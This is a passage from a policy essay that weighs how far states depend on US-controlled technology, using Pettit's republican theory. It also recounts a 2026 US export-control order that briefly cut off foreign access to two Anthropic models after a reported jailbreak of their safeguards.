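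China's leverage has been enough to postpone some American measures and reverse a few recent ones, but the older controls remain and Washington keeps adding new measures. China still cannot buy EUV machines or Nvidia's best chips. On November 16, 2026, a week after both governments extended the truce, BIS issued its new limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley Rein). Later that month, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

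### How long replacement would take

The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by half by 2035. Existing plants there, with their planned expansions, would then cover about half of the mining needed, a quarter of the refining and less than a fifth of the magnet production. Closing the gap would take around $60 billion of investment over ten years. That is less than 1% of the $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China that the agency thinks the full October controls would put at risk.

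Replacement is therefore affordable but slow. For one process that improves magnets, only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. The heavier elements, such as dysprosium and terbium, are the most urgent problem. They cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and S&P Global expects supplies outside China to stay tight through 2027. The G7 countries agreed in 2026 to get less than 60% of their rare earths and magnets from any single country outside the group by 2030. The IEA projects that China will still refine 70% of the world's rare earths in 2035. China uses much of that supply itself, so the target could still be met, but it looks optimistic given the magnet figures.

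A stockpile would help sooner. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed imports would cost all countries outside China about $200 million a year. Governments could then withstand a cutoff long enough to negotiate.

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when China held back shipments during a dispute over a fishing boat. It financed an Australian producer, built up stocks and cut its total demand for rare earths by 30%. China's share of its imports fell from about 90% to about 60%, but Japan was still exposed when China tightened controls again in January 2026. Japan, the EU and the United States also won a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against China's export quotas in 2014, and China dropped the quotas the next year. A similar case would be less promising now because China would defend its licences on security grounds. The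 WTO's appeals body has also had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

### Could another state do the same?

Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and some other EU members also make things that the United States could not quickly replace. Unlike China, they all rely heavily on the United States for their defence.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and withholding them would hurt the American economy more than losing rare-earth magnets would. But it would also anger the country most likely to help Taiwan resist an invasion, and TSMC needs American equipment to keep running. Taiwan has tried restricting chip exports only against a weaker state, South Africa. It announced the limits in September 2025, after South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's diplomatic office, and suspended them two days later.

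The Dutch government can refuse export licences for ASML's machines, but the machines contain American parts, and the government has mostly used this power in ways that Washington wanted. It could also do little in the Nexperia dispute, because China controlled the last stage of production.

Japan leads in several chipmaking chemicals and has used that lead to put pressure on South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea found other suppliers and developed some substitutes. In March 2023 it made a major concession, announcing that a Korean-funded foundation would compensate the victims in place of the Japanese companies. Japan agreed to lift the controls days later, and South Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization. It is hard to say how much the controls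 contributed to the concession, which came nearly four years after they began and under a new president who wanted better relations with Japan.

The EU has a large market and, since December 2023, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it restrict trade, investment and public contracts when another state tries to coerce it. A large majority of member governments must vote to use the law, and some of them fear retaliation. In 2025 the EU negotiated instead of using it. In December of that year, in answer to a question about European buyers, MOFCOM (2025) confirmed that it had approved some general licences, which spare exporters from applying for each shipment.

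Poorer states can hold chokepoints too. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and its export restrictions were the main reason the price rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026. Because China refines most of that cobalt, the Congo can make the metal scarce but cannot choose which countries go without.

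## Do these dependencies already subject most states to one power?

The United States controls or strongly influences five of the six chokepoints below, and China holds the sixth.

| Chokepoint | Who can order a cutoff | Speed | Time to replace | Cost to the state that orders it | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The Dutch government, usually under American pressure | Years for new machines; months without servicing; at once if ASML shuts down EUV machines remotely, as reported | China hopes to make its first EUV chips in 2028–2030 | Lost sales for ASML and American toolmakers; Chinese retaliation | China can retaliate; most buyers have none |
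| Foreign direct product rule | BIS, alone | Weeks to months; longer with a stockpile | About three years for Huawei, and then a generation behind | Lost sales; buyers start to avoid American technology | Licence applications and American courts; bargaining, for a state with a chokepoint of its own |
| Internet names and routes | Prosecutors with a warrant, for a .com site; no office with clear authority, for a whole country | Hours for a site; about two days for a country | Hours for a site that has another domain; days for a country's own users, longer abroad | Other countries may move to a different root | American courts; another domain or root |
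| GPS | The US government, but not for one country's users alone | At once | None for most phones; years for some timing and military equipment | American and allied users may lose the signal too | Three other worldwide systems; no appeal |
| Cloud platforms | The US president, through sanctions that companies then interpret | At once | Most of a year for the ICC's office software; longer for a whole government | Almost nothing for one customer; about €43 billion a year in sales for all of Europe | American courts, a Treasury licence, sometimes a court at home |
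| Rare earths | China's Ministry of Commerce, alone | Weeks | About ten years and $60 billion for all countries outside China | Retaliation; more investment in rival mines and refineries | Retaliation, for a few states; stockpiles |

Most cutoffs the United States can impose are either fast or hard to recover from, but few are both. A ministry can lose its email in a minute, but if it has prepared, it can switch to other software within about a year. A chip factory may wait a decade for a substitute for its best machines, but it can keep running the ones it has as long as someone services them. A rare earth cutoff comes closest to being both, because car plants stopped within weeks and replacing the supply would take about ten years. The United States is among the countries exposed to that cutoff.

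Washington can act alone against a country of its choice in only two of the five fields, chips and cloud services. It still needs the Dutch government to cut off access to ASML's machines, at least until Congress passes the MATCH Act. But it could use several of these powers at once, which makes its position stronger than it looks when each field is considered separately. A country that could replace its email system or find a new chip supplier might not have enough engineers or money to do both in the same year.

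How much a cutoff harms the country imposing it depends more on the size of the target than on the technology, so a threat against a small country or a single institution is more credible than one against the EU.

### Four countries without American technology

Suppose the US government withdrew everything it controls in these fields from one country, while dollar payments continued and other governments did not join in. American companies would close the country's cloud accounts and stop updating its software. Suppliers worldwide would stop sending it goods covered by US export law. Its country-code domain would disappear from the root zone, and its receivers would lose GPS.

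The Netherlands would probably have the worst first week. Many of its offices sign in through Microsoft, so staff could lose access to their files and to programs that other companies run. Phones could still use Galileo for navigation, and Dutch internet providers could keep .nl addresses working within the country. After a year, most offices would probably have email and documents again, but not all their older programs. ASML would have a more serious problem. Its EUV light sources come from San Diego, so it could finish only as many EUV machines as it had sources in stock. It might build the sources in Europe within five years, since its own engineers know the technology.

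The Dutch government could retaliate by forbidding ASML to service machines in American chip factories, which would soon disrupt EUV production there. Few countries of any size could do as much damage in return. But the Netherlands relies on the United States for defence, which is a good reason to doubt that it would do this.

In Brazil, people could probably still pay each other through Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, although most of them use it on phones with American software. Companies and public offices that rent American cloud services would lose them at once. Within a year, the aircraft maker Embraer could not deliver new airliners, because they use American engines. Data centres would have to stop expanding or buy Chinese processors, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that using Huawei's could bring penalties. After five years, Brazil would probably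 depend on Chinese companies for much of the cloud computing it now rents from American ones.

Brazil's best means of retaliation is niobium, a metal that strengthens steel and the alloys in jet engines. Brazil mines about 90% of the world's supply, and the United States mines almost none. Withholding it would raise American manufacturers' costs, but steelmakers can often use other metals instead, and Brazil would lose the sales.

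India could restore basic services sooner than Brazil because it has more domestic software companies. Nayara, for example, moved to an Indian email provider within days of losing Microsoft's. The United States would also suffer some harm in the first week, since Indian companies run computer systems for American banks and retailers, often on American clouds. After a year, many of those banks and retailers would have switched to other providers, and India would be short of the American engines that power its Tejas fighter. After five years, India could have replaced most of the software, but probably not the advanced chips, because its first large chip factory is designed to make older types of chips.

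In return, India could close its market to American internet companies, several of which have more users there than in any other country. It could also restrict exports of the generic medicines that many Americans take, but that would hurt patients and Indian manufacturers.

Iran would lose the least, because the United States has already denied it most of this technology. In the first week, the main new loss would be access from abroad to sites under .ir. Over a year or five years, Iranians would keep buying American chips from smugglers and other goods from China, as they do now. Washington's remaining leverage over Iran in these fields comes mostly from offering to lift restrictions. Iran has no technology that Americans need. It once got its banks back into SWIFT by bargaining over its nuclear programme.

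Most states are in a position like Brazil's or a weaker one. They rely on American technology every day and have no company like ASML or market like India's that could deter a cutoff.

### The reply in four steps

Some people answer objections to supremacy in AI by pointing to this situation. Their argument runs:

1. Most states are exposed to one power's uncontrolled ability to interfere with them.
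2. This order is tolerable.
3. Supremacy in AI would be more of the same.
4. Supremacy in AI would therefore be tolerable too.

### Are most states exposed to one power?

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, defines interference as removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving the chooser about it. Domination comes in degrees, and in the extreme case someone could interfere without loss, difficulty or opposition. American companies would lose €43 billion by leaving Europe. That potential loss limits American power over Europe as a whole, but it does much less to protect one court in The Hague.

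The only choices that count are what Pettit calls a people's sovereign liberties, meaning those that all peoples could exercise at the same time. They do not include attacking a neighbour or using up a shared resource such as a fish stock, so American controls that keep chips out of Russian missiles take away nothing Russia has a claim to. Running a tax office's email or buying processors for televisions would presumably count. Pettit expects states to settle which choices count through long debate and compromise, under an international order that also protects those choices. For now, BIS alone decides which foreign purchases threaten American security.

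Washington also has wide discretion to change its policy. No foreign government had an enforceable say when the United States set national quotas for AI chips in January 2025, or when it abandoned them four months later.

Alliance with the United States gives limited protection against US coercion. Drezner points out that sanctions are more likely to work when the target does not expect further conflict with the country imposing them, which makes allies easier to coerce than enemies. Farrell and Newman recount that when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". European companies left Iran despite his objection.

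Pettit suggests a practical test of whether peoples are free in relation to each other, which is whether their representatives can talk straight. They may bargain hard, but nobody has to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". Even rich allies fall short on this test. The Dutch trade minister talked straight when he said the United States was not the boss of Veldhoven, but if Congress passes the MATCH Act, he plans to ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. The EU has also had to ask for assurances about chips and AI models, and it did not get them.

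Power can also shape what others do without being used. Laborde and Ronzoni (2016), in *What is a Free State?*, argue that globalisation creates unchecked power through which other states and non-state bodies can dominate a country, and so expose its citizens to domination. Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, adds that formal independence and the absence of open interference are not enough to make a country free. Her example is a government that keeps labour standards low because a multinational company might otherwise leave, even if the company never threatens to. ProcoliX similarly gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of sanctions that Washington had not imposed on the court.

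The claim that one power dominates most states faces four main objections. The easiest to support is that several governments hold this kind of power. China controls rare earths, the Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines, and four governments or blocs run worldwide navigation systems. A country that depends on the United States for cloud services and on China for magnets is exposed to two powers. This may help the country if they compete for its business, but either can still harm it.

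The harm that a cutoff would do to the United States itself is also a restraint. It makes the United States unlikely to cut off all of India or the EU, but does little to protect a small state. The restraint depends on the president weighing that harm as his predecessors did, which a vulnerable government cannot ensure.

Private companies and courts can limit the effect of an American order. Microsoft has promised to defend European governments in court, and an American appeals court refused to let creditors seize Iran's internet domain. But companies can also widen an order, as Adobe did when it planned to close every account in Venezuela. Pettit includes multinational corporations among the bodies that can dominate a people, so when Elon Musk decides where Ukraine's army has internet access, he is another person who can interfere with Ukraine. Most foreigners who challenge an order also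 have to do so in an American court under American law.

A state cannot end its dependence as quickly as a supplier can cut off access. Huawei needed about three years and the help of a rich government to return to high-end phones. A state that can end its dependence in a few years has better prospects than one that never can, but it remains exposed until then.

The political scientist John Ikenberry gives the best-developed account of how the United States restrains itself. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he argued that binding international institutions and American restraint had helped keep the postwar order stable, even after the Soviet threat disappeared. In *Power and liberal order* (2005), he describes a bargain in which European and East Asian states accept American leadership and the United States agrees to follow common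 rules and consult them. He thinks the bargain is credible because American politics is open and follows the law, so other governments can anticipate what the United States will do, because those governments have many ways to lobby in Washington, and because institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization commit the United States to particular conduct.

Lobbying sometimes works. The Trump administration dropped the chip quotas after partner governments and chip companies protested. But lobbying gives a government only a hearing, not the control that Pettit's definition requires. When BIS imposed new licence requirements on Brazil and four Asian countries in November 2026, it put the rule into force before inviting their comments.

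Institutions restrain the United States least in the fields where its technological power is greatest. No international body can overrule a BIS export licensing decision or reopen an account that Microsoft has closed because of sanctions. The United States claims that only it can judge its own security interests, and the World Trade Organization has lacked a working appeals body since 2019. The committee that represents governments at ICANN can only give advice.

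Ikenberry also warned in 2005 that the old restraints were becoming harder to maintain without a rival. He feared a "neo-imperial" order of bilateral deals, special relationships and client states. Some recent export rules resemble this. In 2022, for example, BIS exempted countries from parts of its Russia rules if they adopted similar ones. Ikenberry expected the United States to return to common rules because running an empire costs too much and because it would want good institutions in place before China and India caught up. Twenty years later, there is little sign of that return. Walt (2026) titled his work on the United States under Trump *The Predatory Hegemon*, a description far from Ikenberry's.

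The number of dominated states also depends on whether an undemocratic state can be dominated in the sense that matters. Pettit holds, in 2016 and again in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), that domination of a state matters because of its effects on individuals. If so, people in a dictatorship would have less to lose from it, since they already lack control of their government.

*The Domination of States* disputes this restriction, arguing that anyone who dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people in their basic power to constitute themselves politically. It also argues that good results for individuals cannot justify domination, because domination is a lasting relationship rather than a series of separate acts. On this view, American power over Iran would wrong Iranians even if every sanction were meant to help them. The argument seems right at least about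 the future, since Iranians who won control of their government would still be subject to the same American power.

Most states are therefore exposed to one power for advanced chips and cloud services, which most countries cannot replace quickly and have no enforceable say over. This is not true of rare earths or satellite navigation, and only partly true of the internet's domain name system.

### Is the present order tolerable?

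People may tolerate an order because they cannot leave it or because they find it acceptable. The reply works only if they find it acceptable, since an order is not justified by the tolerance of people who cannot leave. Continued use of American technology is good evidence of acceptance only where it would be easy to stop using it.

By that standard, the internet's root zone does best. Other governments could fairly easily have their internet providers use a different root, but most have kept the existing one, even though the two organisations that maintain it are still subject to American law. GPS also does well, because people whose phones can receive four satellite navigation systems still use it. It helps that GPS is free and provides the same service to every civilian user.

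Chips and cloud services are harder to judge. Customers stay both because the products are good and because moving takes years, and their behaviour does not show which reason matters more. European providers' sales tripled between 2017 and 2024 while their market share fell by half, which suggests that many buyers preferred American services. But those buyers chose before the ICC prosecutor lost his Microsoft account because of the 2025 sanctions, and some would probably choose differently today.

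Defenders of the order also point to its benefits for other states. Ikenberry notes that these states have supported it more than resisted it, in return for protection and access to American markets and technology. He also cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who welcomes an American "liberal empire" because it provides order, security and other public goods. These benefits are large, and a government could reasonably prefer this order to any realistic alternative.

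These dependencies do not settle whether the order is free of domination. Pettit imagines a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects well from each other but is free to stop, like a slave's kindly master. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for how a state treats its own citizens. If they control the government on equal terms, they can regard an unwelcome decision as bad luck and need not suspect a hostile or partial will behind it. The test applies fairly well to relations between states. A Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American competitor in the same town can be exempt, so the Malaysian company has good reason to suspect more than bad luck.

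Whether states should put up with the order also depends on what could replace it. Ronzoni proposes joint institutions strong enough to stop states and companies from dominating any country, but still controlled by the separate peoples. That could mean undoing some economic integration. She rejects both a world government and a return to the days when states did as they liked. *Free states for free citizens!?* notes that other republicans reject this focus on states and prefer more global forms of decision-making, even a world federation. Ronzoni admits that her plan needs demanding solidarity between countries, and she is only cautiously optimistic about getting it. If nothing like her plan is feasible soon, governments may be right to live with American power for now while they reduce their exposure to it.

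The order is bearable mainly because the harm it can do is limited. The Netherlands, Brazil and India would suffer badly in the first year, but would probably have most ordinary services back within five years. They would still have their own armies, laws and food, and could turn to other suppliers. This is probably what most people mean when they call the order tolerable, which is a much weaker claim than calling it fair.

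### Would more of the same be tolerable?

Whether supremacy in AI would be more of the same depends on how far frontier models change the answers to the five questions. But even if it were the same kind of power, more of it could still leave states much worse off, just as people who can afford a 10% tax may be ruined by a 60% one. A country that loses its cloud accounts can recover because it still has computers, engineers and foreign suppliers that Washington does not control. If it also came to depend on Washington for those, recovery would be much harder.

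The argument also moves too quickly from accepting an old dependence to accepting a new one. Governments put up with existing dependence largely because undoing it is expensive. A ministry that uses Microsoft's identity service may need years to replace it, so keeping it for now can be sensible even if the minister thinks the arrangement is a mistake. That reason does not apply to a system the ministry has not yet bought. Similarly, the cost of dismantling American control over chips is a reason to tolerate it for a while, but not a reason to let anyone acquire similar power over AI. If the present order wrongs other states, its long duration does not give the United States a right to wrong them further.

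Supporters of the reply can still demand that anyone who opposes American supremacy in AI on the ground that other states could not control it also object to BIS's power over chips, or explain what makes AI different. Pettit and Ronzoni can easily meet this demand because they already object to the present order. Pettit says the world falls far short of his ideal, and Laborde and Ronzoni call their position "deeply critical of the status quo".

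People who are content with the order Ikenberry describes but alarmed by supremacy in AI have a harder case to make. They have to show that AI would remove some of what makes American power bearable now, such as the other suppliers a country can turn to, the time it has to adjust or the losses Washington suffers when it uses its power.

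## The June 2026 order on foreign access to two frontier AI models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two most capable models. The order, which lasted 18 days, was the first time the United States had used export controls to cut off access to a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models available at a given time).

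Most people use such models through the cloud, so the developer can cut them off as quickly as Microsoft can close an email account.

### From the first letter to the last

The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 can find unknown security flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks and had been available for barely a week when the order was issued.

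Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Business Standard carried Bloomberg's report. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date.

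Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The US government seems to have kept its access. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites US officials and company executives who said the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

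Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, and Reddie (2026) quotes its main provision in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the restrictions on Fable 5. For the next four days, a Canadian employee of a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while the Canadian government still needed a licence for either model.

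On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that his department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

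Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved Glasswing organisations, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen that group.

### Why the government acted

The first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher found it and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises a Politico account of the tense calls that followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to win over Lutnick and other senior officials.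 One White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

The government may have had a second reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Lutnick cited laws that concern use by foreign military intelligence, and these would fit that suspicion better than they fit a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

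Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which led Fable 5 to find a few minor flaws that were already known. In its June 30 announcement, Anthropic (2026) named eight other models that it said could produce the same result, including some of its own older models, two from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get elsewhere, even from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it without the government's evidence.

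Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, it said, developers would have to stop releasing new models. The government could answer that jailbreaking Fable 5 matters more than jailbreaking a weaker model, because Fable 5's safeguards restrict access to Mythos-level hacking ability. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any of that ability, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the new safeguards would also send some routine coding and debugging to an older model, Opus 4.8.

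The government has not published the Amazon finding, its own evaluation or the standard the new safeguards had to meet. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations, and asked whether other models had the same capability and who would decide to restore access. At a hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Sadden reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

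### The legal basis

Both models are American, so the Commerce Department did not need the foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over them. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. They worked together with two established features of export law:

- **The "is-informed" letter.** BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule, but it can also impose one on a single company by writing to it. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.
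- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR.** BIS can send this kind of letter if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.** This lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
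- **Deemed exports.** Under the EAR, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a company in Texas shows controlled designs to an engineer from India, it has exported them to India, even if they never leave the office. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreigners for this purpose.

Before the department identifies a technology as "emerging", section 4817 requires it to follow a process that includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed this process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it.

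The order's worldwide reach is also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, yet a hospital in Norway would have needed a licence to use Fable 5. BIS could argue that Chinese or Russian agents can open an account from Norway, so excluding only the listed countries would not keep them out. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but they find no precedent for a requirement covering every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, also called the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

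### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lawyers had a more basic doubt about whether anything had been exported at all. If a lawyer in Nairobi asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, only the question and the answer cross the border. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, stay on the company's servers. Someone who downloads a program has a copy and can go on using it.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on this guidance and that the opinions were still on BIS's website after the Anthropic order. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, the closest precedent, covered only models' weights, not their use over the internet.

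It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, such as a missile or a machine tool. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Anthropic's models were required.

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS did not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. Congress had still not passed the bill when BIS issued its data-centre rule in November.

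The government's best argument is that when a model writes working attack code for a user abroad, the code sent across the border could itself be controlled technology. Mayer Brown considers it possible that BIS was targeting such output and did not mean to claim authority over AI models in general. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it does little to justify stopping the lawyer in Nairobi from using a model to summarise a contract.

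A court nearly had to consider these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

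Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms this. The case ended there, so no judge ruled on whether remote use is an export. Legion might well have lost, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on challenging federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had no power to issue the order, not just that it had used its power unreasonably.

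### Government approval for new models

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise a mandatory licensing system. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits this limit to Trump's adviser David Sacks, who nevertheless supported the action against Anthropic.

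OpenAI used the system two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

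In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took OpenAI's delay to show that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly described the executive order itself as a compulsory approval system in practice. In July, Kessler came close to confirming that approval was compulsory in practice. Asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not.

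The system also gives the White House a say in who may use a model. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, thought this might be the first time the US government had to decide who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities, and complained that it was improvising. The clearest example is the annex to the June 26 letter, which let named organisations use Mythos 5 while everyone else waited. A government may have good reasons to give hospitals and power companies a powerful hacking tool first, but foreign ones need the same protection, and no public rule sets out how they can get onto such a list.

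The White House said it had finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it while most open-source developers had not.

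The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then Trump and six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cover the companies' own safety controls and audits, but not access for other countries. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies will have minimum controls in place by January 31, 2027.

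A foreign government's access therefore depends on the model. It can use Fable 5 like any other customer unless the Commerce Department restores the controls. To use Mythos 5, it needs a place in Project Glasswing. Anthropic has said it would give access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but it is working with the US government on the expansion. For an unreleased model, a foreign government may have to wait while American officials and the developer agree on the first users under rules that foreign governments cannot read.

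### How other governments responded

The European Commission first said that it was assessing what the order meant for its citizens. It acknowledged that the models raised serious security concerns but said they were also useful for cyber defence. The Irish Times reported that the Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. But according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on July 1 that the Commission was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The earlier access may have been only to Fable 5. OpenAI's model reduced the harm from losing Anthropic's, but Washington could restrict it too.

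Some members of the European Parliament called the American power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. The Commission responded more cautiously, sending a delegation to the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, but Regnier insisted that EU laws were not negotiable.

Britain had worked more closely with Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the wording Bloomberg quoted made no exception for allies or official testers, so the British staff who had tested the safeguards would have needed an American licence to keep using the model.

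Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls, so that countries would apply similar standards instead of having them "imposed". He did not object to controls as such, but was asking for a share of control over Washington's power to restrict access. That is closer to what Pettit's theory requires than an exemption, which would last only as long as Washington allowed it.

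Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times that export controls were badly suited to the problem because they kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence just when those governments needed them. The order also clashed with American trade policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that since July 2025 the United States has had a programme to sell allies complete packages of AI infrastructure, tools and models, with faster export licensing for selected participants. Customers considering these packages now had to take into account that the models might be withdrawn overnight. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies could conclude that they should not build their future on American AI.

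African governments had even less influence, Yasmine Abdillahi argues in a piece for the Atlantic Council. They had no part in the dispute and little AI infrastructure of their own to fall back on or bargain with. She compares the order with American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, when companies sold weakened security products abroad. In that case, the EU obtained looser rules for its members first, and African states benefited later without having shaped the outcome.

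Abdillahi considers four ways for African states to reduce the risk. They could require AI companies to run their models on local servers, but an American company would still have to obey an American order. They could buy from China, but that would only add a foreign supplier or replace one with another. Building African capacity could take five to ten years. She therefore thinks the most urgent step is for African states to negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or regional bodies, because they could start at once. It is less clear what they would offer in return. The EU has a large market and the UAE has money to invest in AI, but Abdillahi says most African states have little to bargain with.

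### What Pax Silica asks of its members

In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group formed to secure the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. The US State Department launched the group in December 2025, and Britain was among the first members.

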